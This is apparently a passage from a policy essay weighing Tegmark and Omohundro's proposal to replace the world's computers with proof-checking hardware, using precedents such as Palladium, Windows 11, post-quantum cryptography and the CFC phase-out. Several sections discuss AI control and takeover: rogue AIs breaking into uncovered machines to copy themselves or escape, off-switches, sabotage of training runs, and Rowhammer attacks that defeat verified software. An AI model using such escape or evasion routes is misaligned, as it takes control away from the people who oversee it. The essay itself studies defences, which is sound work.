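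A stricter rule would cost more. About 1.5 billion PCs are in use, by a Dell executive's estimate in heise online's *Windows 10*. Replacing them at $600 each would cost $900 billion, and replacing four billion phones at $250 each would cost another $1 trillion. The prices and the number of phones are round guesses. With the accelerators, the total is about $2.9 trillion, or less than 3% of the world's annual output. This total leaves out ordinary servers, the labour of writing proofs, and the value of what the old machines would have produced in the meantime.

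Waiting makes the accelerators more expensive to replace. If capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year while the price of computing falls by 30%, the bill grows by

2.6 × 0.7 = 1.82

times a year. By July 2028, the earliest date by which chip firms might finish developing much simpler controls, it would be nearly $3 trillion.

Tegmark and Omohundro think such sums could be justified. They note that world output in 2023 was about $105 trillion and ask how much human survival is worth: "$1 trillion? $50 trillion?" But the spending would only reduce the risk of catastrophe, and humanity might survive without it. Suppose we value avoiding a catastrophe at only ten years of world output, about $1,050 trillion. Spending $1 trillion is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, and spending $50 trillion if it lowers it by about 5 points. A 0.1-point reduction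 seems quite plausible for hardware that works, but spending $50 trillion would be hard to defend if the programme left many dangerous machines running or if the same money could reduce the risk more in some other way.

### Would it give someone too much power?

In 2002 Microsoft announced a plan called Palladium to add a protected area to Windows PCs. Special hardware would prevent all other software, including the rest of Windows, from accessing chosen programs and their data. A PC could also use attestation to show another computer which program it was running, so a bank could refuse to deal with a customer whose banking software had been altered. An industry alliance that included Microsoft, Intel and IBM was promoting a similar approach under the name "trusted computing".

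Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, warned that this would let companies and governments control what people did with their own computers. A software company could make its customers' documents unreadable in a rival's program, and a government could have documents it disliked deleted remotely. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, called the idea "treacherous computing".

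Microsoft replied that owners could leave Palladium switched off and that ordinary programs would run as before. This was a fair answer to the claim that PCs would refuse unapproved software. It was a weaker answer to the worry about attestation, because owners would have little choice if banks, employers and websites dealt only with PCs that had the feature on. In 2003 Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed an "owner override" that would let owners decide what their PCs reported about themselves. Microsoft scaled Palladium back the following year, and the main part that reached customers was disk encryption in Windows Vista.

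Proof-checking hardware would take more control away from owners than Palladium would have. It couldn't have an off switch or an override, because a terrorist using a GPU may well own it.

Proof-checking hardware could give companies less power in one respect, though. A chip that requires a signature lets the signer decide which programs run. Anyone can write a proof, and the chip would check it the same way whichever company it came from. The power would lie with whoever writes the specification. But a chip would have to rely on signatures instead of proofs for today's AI, and the signer could reject a competitor's model or one that a government found embarrassing.

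In October 2023, on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI*, the host asked Omohundro to imagine a totalitarian state that used proof-checking hardware to forbid people from doing almost anything. Omohundro agreed that it would be bad if "totalitarian forces" gained control of the system. He called the problem critical and said he had only initial thoughts about it. He would not let just anyone write an important contract, meaning a rule that the hardware enforces. Each contract would have to be provably consistent with a meta-contract above it, and so on up to something like the US Bill of Rights. Different societies would choose different values for the top level.

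The hierarchy would work well for rules about procedure. If the top level requires signatures from two thirds of the members before an update takes effect, a chip can check that exactly. It would work badly for a right such as free speech, because somebody would first have to define political speech formally, and the people writing the definition might be the ones most likely to abuse it. Voting rules also depend on a list of voters. If an update needs approval from 60% of citizens, each with a cryptographic key, a government that issues the keys could create millions for people who don't exist, and the chips would accept their votes as valid.

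Publishing the specification would help, because anyone could then see which programs it excludes, and opponents could challenge an unfair rule before it took effect. Experts in many countries could also confirm that a checker of only a few hundred lines does what its makers claim. But openness doesn't protect people who can see that a rule is unfair and have no say in changing it. Tegmark and Omohundro, who share this concern, say that companies have become better at capturing their regulators, and that technical safety work won't be enough if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its government.

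These safeguards therefore seem most useful in countries that already have honest elections and independent courts. Elsewhere, people often evade censorship with software their governments haven't approved, and universal proof-checking hardware could stop them. Limiting the rule to large data centres would avoid most of this harm, because people could still run what they liked at home. But the guarantee would then depend on home computers being harmless, which looks less likely as open-weight models improve.

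### Huawei and ZTE equipment in US networks

The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 set up a programme that pays smaller US phone and internet companies to remove equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese firms that the US government considers a security risk. The US communications regulator, the FCC, runs the programme. According to its *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), the approved costs came to $4.98 billion, but Congress provided only $1.9 billion at first. The FCC could cover about 39.5% of the approved costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026). Congress let the FCC borrow the rest in December 2024, and the FCC repaid the loan in 2026 with money from the sale of radio frequencies.

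Most of the companies had until 8 May 2026 to finish. By mid-June they had certified 53 of the 126 main projects as complete, or 42%. About 35% of the companies that sent the FCC a recent update reported trouble getting new equipment, twice the share of six months earlier. Others were short of workers or waiting for permits. The FCC gave 26 companies more time in May and approved 14 more requests in October, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *FCC OKs 14 More 'Rip And Replace' Extensions*. One larger recipient, Level 3, has until May 2027.

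A company that breaks the rules and doesn't fix the violation must repay all the money it received. In practice the FCC has been fairly patient, though it refused two extension requests in March. One came from a Texas school district that blamed the global shortage of memory chips without explaining how the shortage had prevented the work, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Rejects Rip-And-Replace Extension Requests* (2026). In May the FCC proposed a $14,000 fine for a company that turned away its inspectors.

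Other companies' products also contain Huawei's chips. In October 2026 the FCC began refusing to authorise new devices with certain components from firms on its security list, and it soon blocked two products that contained chips from a Huawei subsidiary. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) notes that manufacturers have no central list of the firms whose components are banned. Permanent rules for equipment that the FCC approved earlier are still pending. A programme to replace AI chips would have similar trouble with chips inside cars, medical scanners and other machines that few people think of as computers.

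### The security chip in Windows 11

Trusted computing eventually reached most PCs, in a milder form. Microsoft launched Windows 11 in October 2021 and required PCs to have a TPM 2.0, a security component that stores cryptographic keys, and to support Secure Boot, which checks signatures on the software that starts the PC. No law made owners switch, but Microsoft pressed them to by ending normal support for Windows 10 in October 2025. PCs still running it got no new security updates after that unless their owners joined an extension programme.

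A month later, Dell's executive estimated that 500 million PCs could run Windows 11 but hadn't switched, and that another 500 million couldn't run it. At $600 each, replacing the PCs that couldn't run it would cost their owners $300 billion. Windows 10's share of Windows PCs fell from about 42% in October 2025 to 26% in May 2026, according to StatCounter figures in BGR's *Windows 10 Is No Longer As Safe As It Used To Be*.

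Help Net Security's *The Windows 10 hangover is becoming a security problem* (2026) reports a different count from Lansweeper, a company that keeps inventories of computers for businesses. Lansweeper found Windows 10 on only 16.9% of devices, and just 2.8% of those failed Windows 11's hardware requirements. Part of the difference may be that businesses replace PCs sooner than households do. Microsoft doesn't publish figures, so outsiders can't tell how many old PCs remain.

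Microsoft has also moved its deadline by a year, so home users can now get Windows 10 security updates until October 2027, for $30 or, in many cases, for free. Sims suggests in *Windows 10's free security updates now extend to October 2027* that the price of new PCs, driven up by AI data centres' demand for memory, may have influenced the decision. A programme to replace AI chips would compete for the same memory.

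The requirement annoyed many owners, even though they can still run the programs they want. TechSpot's *Windows 11 hits 72% share as Windows 10 fades* describes a backlash from expert users and businesses who feel they are losing control of their machines. Some have found ways to install Windows 11 on unsupported PCs, and others are leaving Windows. The French government plans to move 2.5 million workstations to Linux, a free operating system, because it wants to depend less on foreign technology.

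### The move to post-quantum cryptography

A large quantum computer could break the public-key cryptography that protects most internet traffic. No such computer exists yet, but work to replace that cryptography has begun, and it affects almost every device that communicates securely. Omohundro expects the internet to need new algorithms, and he told the Future of Life Institute that he was trying to design his provable contracts without any public-key cryptography.

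The US standards agency, NIST, started looking for replacements in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024. In 2022 the US government set a target of 2035 for moving its own systems. Two years later, the White House estimated the cost at about $7.1 billion for civilian agencies alone. No reliable estimate exists for the whole world.

Web traffic moved quickly because a few companies could change the software on both ends of a connection. By late 2025, more than half of the human web traffic passing through Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, used the new method for agreeing on keys. Digital signatures are taking longer, as are devices such as payment terminals and satellites, which may have the old algorithms built in. Anyone who recorded encrypted messages before the change will still be able to decrypt them when a powerful enough quantum computer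 becomes available.

### CFCs and the factories in eastern China

CFCs are gases that destroy the ozone layer. In the 1980s, manufacturers used about a million tonnes of them a year in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve the use of CFCs, and they soon agreed to phase them out completely. Rich countries had to finish by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. A fund paid for by richer countries has approved more than $4 billion to help poorer ones make the change, though industry's total costs were higher.

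The Protocol is the most successful of the four, but it let owners keep using their old refrigerators until the equipment wore out. CFCs are still leaking from old foam.

Some factories also cheated. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and his colleagues reported that emissions of one gas, CFC-11, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, although reported production was close to zero. The next year another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Investigators had already found foam makers there using the banned gas because it was cheaper. China cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level. Even though every country had joined the treaty, it took about six years to notice the cheating and publish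 the evidence.

### How similar are these cases?

The table compares the four replacements with the one that Tegmark and Omohundro want.

| Replacement | Could leftovers undo the benefit? | Could anyone penalise those who didn't take part? | Was there a substitute at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei and ZTE equipment | Only partly, mostly in the networks that kept it | Yes, through funding and fines | Yes, from other manufacturers |
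| Windows 11 | Only partly, mostly for the PC's owner and network | Yes, by withholding updates | Yes, PCs with the security chip were on sale |
| Post-quantum cryptography | Yes for a given connection, but not for others | Partly, by refusing old connections | No, standards came eight years later |
| CFCs | No, the damage depends on the amount released | Yes, through trade restrictions | For some uses, with others following soon |
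| Proof-checking hardware | Yes, for the worldwide guarantee | Less and less, as more states make their own chips | No |

The CFC phase-out is a limited precedent for a worldwide hardware rule, even though every country joined, because a little cheating did only a little harm, as with leaded petrol. Illegal CFC-11 emissions of 13,000 tonnes, about 4% of the peak, slightly delayed the ozone layer's recovery, whereas 4% of the world's AI accelerators would have the computing power of 1.6 million H100s. Cheating was also easier to detect than a hidden computer would be, because the gas reached monitoring stations in other countries.

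Replacing old cryptographic methods is a closer parallel. If a server still accepts even one weak old method, an attacker can sometimes trick it into using that method instead of a new one. Engineers can fix this by making the server reject old methods. Covered computers could likewise refuse to communicate with uncovered ones. That would make it harder for an AI on an uncovered computer to attack covered ones, but the uncovered computer could still run the AI.

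The lack of a substitute may be the greatest difficulty at first. Governments moved the CFC deadline for rich countries from 2000 to 1996 partly because alternatives arrived sooner than expected, whereas the FCC and Microsoft have both had to give people more time. The alternatives also did nearly the same job as CFCs, and most people never noticed their refrigerators had changed, but buyers of AI chips would notice at once if their chips could no longer run language models.

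## How much safety does partial replacement give?

How much safety partial replacement gives depends on what an attacker needs. Replacing 99% of the world's AI accelerators would do a lot to stop someone who needs tens of thousands of them, but very little to stop someone who needs eight. Proven software in a power grid or a missile silo would protect it regardless of what computers other people own.

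### Which machines should come first?

Tegmark and Omohundro list nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories as the first priorities, followed by GPUs and the industry that makes them. They add that control over this industry could limit how fast frontier AI advances.

The first replacements on this list are much easier than the rest. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and each government owns its weapons, so it can replace their controls without anyone else's consent. A government that puts proof-checking hardware in its missile silos is also safer from hackers immediately, even if every rival refuses to do the same. With GPUs, much of the benefit goes to other people, so each state may wait for the others to act.

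Proofs would fix only some of the weaknesses in such places. Tegmark and Omohundro recall that the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years. A lock proven to open only for the correct code would still open for anyone who guessed eight zeros.

Goldhaber and Omohundro argue that as more infrastructure becomes provably secure, rogue AIs and people who misuse AI have fewer places to cause disruption, and that expanding this "formally safe zone" makes a takeover by any AI harder. They suggest building small demonstration networks first, such as a camera system with proofs for everything from the hardware to the software. Others could then adopt the design quickly after a serious AI attack.

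This seems right for an AI that has to break into other people's computers to copy itself or to get money and equipment, because it couldn't break into the proven ones. AI agents reached the systems of outside organisations in 2026, so third parties' uncovered machines matter. The argument is weaker when someone willingly runs a dangerous AI on their own computer, since the AI doesn't need to break in to get started.

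### Degrees of assurance

The manifesto presents safety as something a system either has or lacks. A year later, a larger group that included Tegmark and Omohundro described safety as a matter of degree in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). The paper proposes systems with three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of an AI's actions, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows how well the AI meets the specification according to the model.

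"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" rates world models, specifications and verifiers on separate scales. World models run from 0 to 5. At level 0 there is no model, at level 3 human experts have audited the whole model, and at level 5 the safety proof holds in every possible world, so it needs no model. Specifications run from 0 to 7. Level 3 is hand-written rules for a few easily stated properties, and level 7 would cover everything people want in every situation. Verifiers run from 0 to 10. Level 1 is informal testing, and level 9 is a reliable upper limit on the chance of failure, which includes full proofs. At level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read.

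A system can score high on one scale and low on another. For example, a chip that checked only how programs use memory would have a level 9 verifier but a specification of about level 3.

Dalrymple and colleagues also show how an imperfect world model weakens a proof. Suppose engineers prove that a controller keeps a power station within safe limits, and the model of the station has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong in any given hour. The station then stays within those limits for n hours with a probability of at least

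(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ,

which is 93% for a month and 42% for a year. For this reason, they suggest that operators might deploy an AI for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

They argue that even if the ambitious versions fail, partial successes such as verified sensors, remote off-switches and chips that work only in a permitted area would be useful. But they acknowledge that technical solutions won't be enough unless people implement them globally. Their scales measure how good the assurance is for one system, not how many systems have it.

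Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, says in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the approach doesn't promise "100% safety". A proof might show, for example, that a component has at most a 1% chance of overheating. The world model can also use cautious assumptions where it can't be precise. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, she would compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require a simulation of the whole human body. She accepts that the test is too hard for now. It would also pass a virus that kills crops, unless someone thought to add a rule about crops.

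Ammann thinks the approach suits fields that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and she expects it to matter most for critical infrastructure. She doesn't think it suits chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for something as open as human language. Her view is a good argument for partial replacement, though it doesn't cover the language models that many people worry about most.

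### An attacker who needs a data centre, and one who needs a server

Suppose the world has 40 million H100-equivalents and an attacker can buy, rent or steal 5% of the uncovered ones. The table shows how long the attacker would take to repeat Grok 4's training at the efficiency assumed earlier, and how many eight-H100 servers the same chips would fill. One such server can run a large open-weight model.

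| Share of accelerators covered | H100-equivalents left uncovered | H100-equivalents the attacker gets | Time to repeat Grok 4's training | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 million | 2 million | 6 days | 250,000 |
| 90% | 4 million | 200,000 | 2 months | 25,000 |
| 98% | 800,000 | 40,000 | 10 months | 5,000 |
| 99% | 400,000 | 20,000 | 19 months | 2,500 |
| 99.9% | 40,000 | 2,000 | 16 years | 250 |
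| 99.99% | 4,000 | 200 | 160 years | 25 |

Partial replacement works well against an attacker who has to train a large model, and a guarantee against this one danger doesn't require replacing every chip. At 99% coverage, the training takes 19 months, which gives other people time to notice a data centre with 20,000 chips. Above 99.92%, fewer than 32,000 H100-equivalents remain, too few to repeat the training within a year even if an attacker had them all.

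This protection wouldn't last. If better training methods cut the computing needed by a factor of three each year, then after three years the 16 years in the table would shrink to about seven months. Coverage would have to keep rising just to hold off this attacker.

Even at 99.99% coverage, someone who needs one server could still get one of the 25 that remain, and the table doesn't count gaming PCs, which can run smaller models. Scarcity would probably raise the price. If the price of a $200,000 server rose to $2 million, many criminals would give up, but a government or a rich terrorist group could still pay.

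Some attacks need several devices, which helps the defender. Suppose a group that wants to release a virus has a 20% chance of finding an uncovered computer, a 20% chance of finding an uncovered DNA synthesiser and a 20% chance of finding an uncovered drone. If these chances are independent, it finds all three with a probability of

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend several layers of protection for similar reasons. The true figure would be higher than 0.8%, because a group that is good at finding one forbidden device is probably good at finding others, and it could release the virus without a drone. But if any one of the three chances falls to zero, so does their product. It therefore makes sense to replace every unit of whichever essential device is rarest and hardest to find a substitute for. That is probably the synthesiser, since there are far fewer of them than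 computers.

### A power company with and without proven software

A defender can also reduce the harm that uncovered computers do. Suppose that AI-assisted hackers attack a power company 200 times a year. Each attack has a 1% chance of getting in through a software flaw and, separately, a 0.1% chance of getting in by deceiving an employee. The chance that at least one attack succeeds during the year is

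1 − (0.99 × 0.999)²⁰⁰ ≈ 89%.

If the company replaces its systems with proven ones that have no such flaws, only the employees remain as a way in, and the chance falls to

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

The company gets this benefit without anyone else's cooperation, but other people's computers still affect its risk. If cheap AI on uncovered machines raises the number of attacks to 2,000 a year, the chance of a successful one rises back to about 86%, even though the company's software is perfect.

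The benefit also depends on how far damage spreads. Imagine ten power companies of equal size, nine of which run verified software. Hackers will concentrate on the tenth. If they can black out only that company's customers, the other 90% of the population keeps its power. If a failure at one company can bring down the whole grid, the nine may have gained very little. Engineers can partly control how far a failure spreads, for instance by letting each region disconnect from a failing neighbour, and that may be cheaper than verifying all the software.

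Ammann is optimistic about this kind of defence. She argues that AI tools that find bugs help attackers as much as defenders, whereas formally verified software could end the contest between them. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty for MIRI, are less hopeful. They expect AI to make some attacks, perhaps including those with biological weapons, cheap to carry out and practically impossible to defend against. They also expect a period in which AI can attack infrastructure that nobody has yet secured, even where defenders can eventually win. Such a period seems very likely because replacement would take so long, though Ammann could still be right about software in the long run.

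### What could handle the machines that remain?

Scher and colleagues would start by putting chips already sold under inspection, because they think the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. They don't think voluntary registration would be enough, since some owners would refuse and the US and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Governments would instead search for chips using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity data, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Large clusters would have to move into monitored facilities, where their owners could keep running existing AI models.

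This plan could deal with legacy machines much sooner than Tegmark and Omohundro's because it doesn't have to wait for a new chip. Proof-checking hardware would mainly make the plan less burdensome. Under the draft, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and would have to confirm that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods. A chip that accepted only approved programs could do this automatically and let companies reveal less about their work. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant controls on chips for much the same reason. But a usage meter and a signature check would probably provide most of these benefits without any proofs.

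Inspection works less well for small machines. If training methods improve threefold a year, the draft's limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below one within three years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable, although they say such bans are normally a bad idea. They also admit that limits on training wouldn't be enough once someone had trained a model that could cause a catastrophe. Governments would then have to control who runs it, which would be more intrusive. Proof-checking hardware in ordinary computers could in principle help with that, but ordinary computers would be the hardest to replace.

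Governments could go further and shut the chips down. The draft doesn't call for this, because Scher and colleagues want people to keep the benefits of current AI. They acknowledge that, as a result, a country that broke the agreement would already have the hardware to build superintelligence quickly. They say a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments instead dismantled both the chips and the industry that makes them.

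After a shutdown, no AI chips would be in legal use, so a proof checker would have none to control. But governments could make proof checkers a condition of restarting production, and there would then be no large stock of older chips in use alongside the new ones. Omohundro has argued that a pause has long-term value only if people use the extra time, and that they should use it to work out how to implement provable safety. Scher and colleagues suggest other conditions for lifting their restrictions, above all that researchers have a record, over several years, of solving problems in making AI do what people intend.

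A third possibility needs no treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states already deter one another from racing to superintelligence, because each can sabotage the others' projects. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that felt threatened might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a rival's training run, then launch open cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, with missiles close to a last resort.

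The threat is most credible against very large data centres, which are hard to hide and hard to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. But a state can't deter a terrorist with a single server if it doesn't know he exists. Against terrorists, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on tracking chips and keeping the weights of dangerous models secret, but secrecy doesn't help once someone has published the weights.

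Proof-checking hardware could make this deterrence more stable or less. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections, so that states don't sabotage data centres that merely serve customers, and they mention off-switches under joint control. A data centre that could prove it was obeying an agreed limit, without revealing its code, would help with both. Ammann similarly argues that two parties that don't trust each other could both check that a cluster had not exceeded an agreed amount of computing.

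However, the proven software that keeps hackers out of a power station would also keep them out of a secret superintelligence project. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles and would be dangerously unstable. A state that secured its AI data centres in this way and then refused inspections could make a military attack on them more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such defences to the anti-missile systems that the US and the Soviet Union agreed to limit in 1972.

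### Would the effort be better spent elsewhere?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds would rather ask directly which threats matter and why, but he still wants verification to be one part of a varied research effort. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs with randomly generated inputs. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects to exaggerated claims about verification. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. He says that proving a DNA sequence is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't yet know what all of our DNA does.

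Ammann largely agrees with him about language models, but replies that the proofs would concern a formal model of the world, not the network's weights. On DNA, Omohundro replies that he meant a list of sequences approved by a biosafety board, so the synthesiser would only need to check the list. This is a good answer, although the manifesto's requirement that designs be "provably safe for humans" is much stronger.

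In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called the research programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. He complained that its advocates limit it to well-understood, closed problems when arguing that it is feasible, but cite the dangers of near-future AI when arguing that it is important. Another commenter thought "vaporware" was unfair because the 2024 paper was less than a year old and funded projects were under way. Lee's verified GPU and progress in vericoding have since strengthened the case for proofs about computers. Hatfield-Dodds's doubts are greatest about proofs involving people, germs and other things outside the machine, and neither development includes such a proof.

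His complaint identifies a real weakness in the case for starting small, because proofs are feasible for power grids but not for the language models that might attack them. The grids are still worth protecting. One commenter in the same discussion said that better software security would be great but wasn't really an AI safety programme. Another replied that the two were inseparable, because a hostile state could otherwise steal the most powerful models. Hatfield-Dodds's own method would also help in planning a partial replacement, since choosing sensibly between synthesisers and data centres requires asking who might attack and what they would need.

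Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would wipe out humanity. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the book's website, answers "No." Yudkowsky and Soares think a proof of safety is probably impossible even in principle, because it would depend on a description of the world that might be wrong.

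Rowhammer is an attack that exploits electrical disturbance between neighboring memory cells. Suppose a proof based on a computer's circuit diagram shows that a program can't change a particular cell. The program could still alter it by rapidly changing the cells on either side. A power company that installed proven software but kept its ordinary memory chips could therefore still be vulnerable. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people have hacked formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. They propose proofs that go down to the physics of each memory device, sensor and processor, which would mean replacing the hardware too.

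Yudkowsky and Soares also say that they accept justified risks and would not demand a proof even if one were possible. They compare humanity to a car heading for a cliff, where stopping is more urgent than checking the seat belts. If they are right about superintelligence, a proven power grid wouldn't save anyone from it, and Ammann doesn't claim that it would. She has in mind an AI powerful enough to help criminals cause large-scale harm, or to escape and copy itself, but not to discover and exploit new laws of physics.
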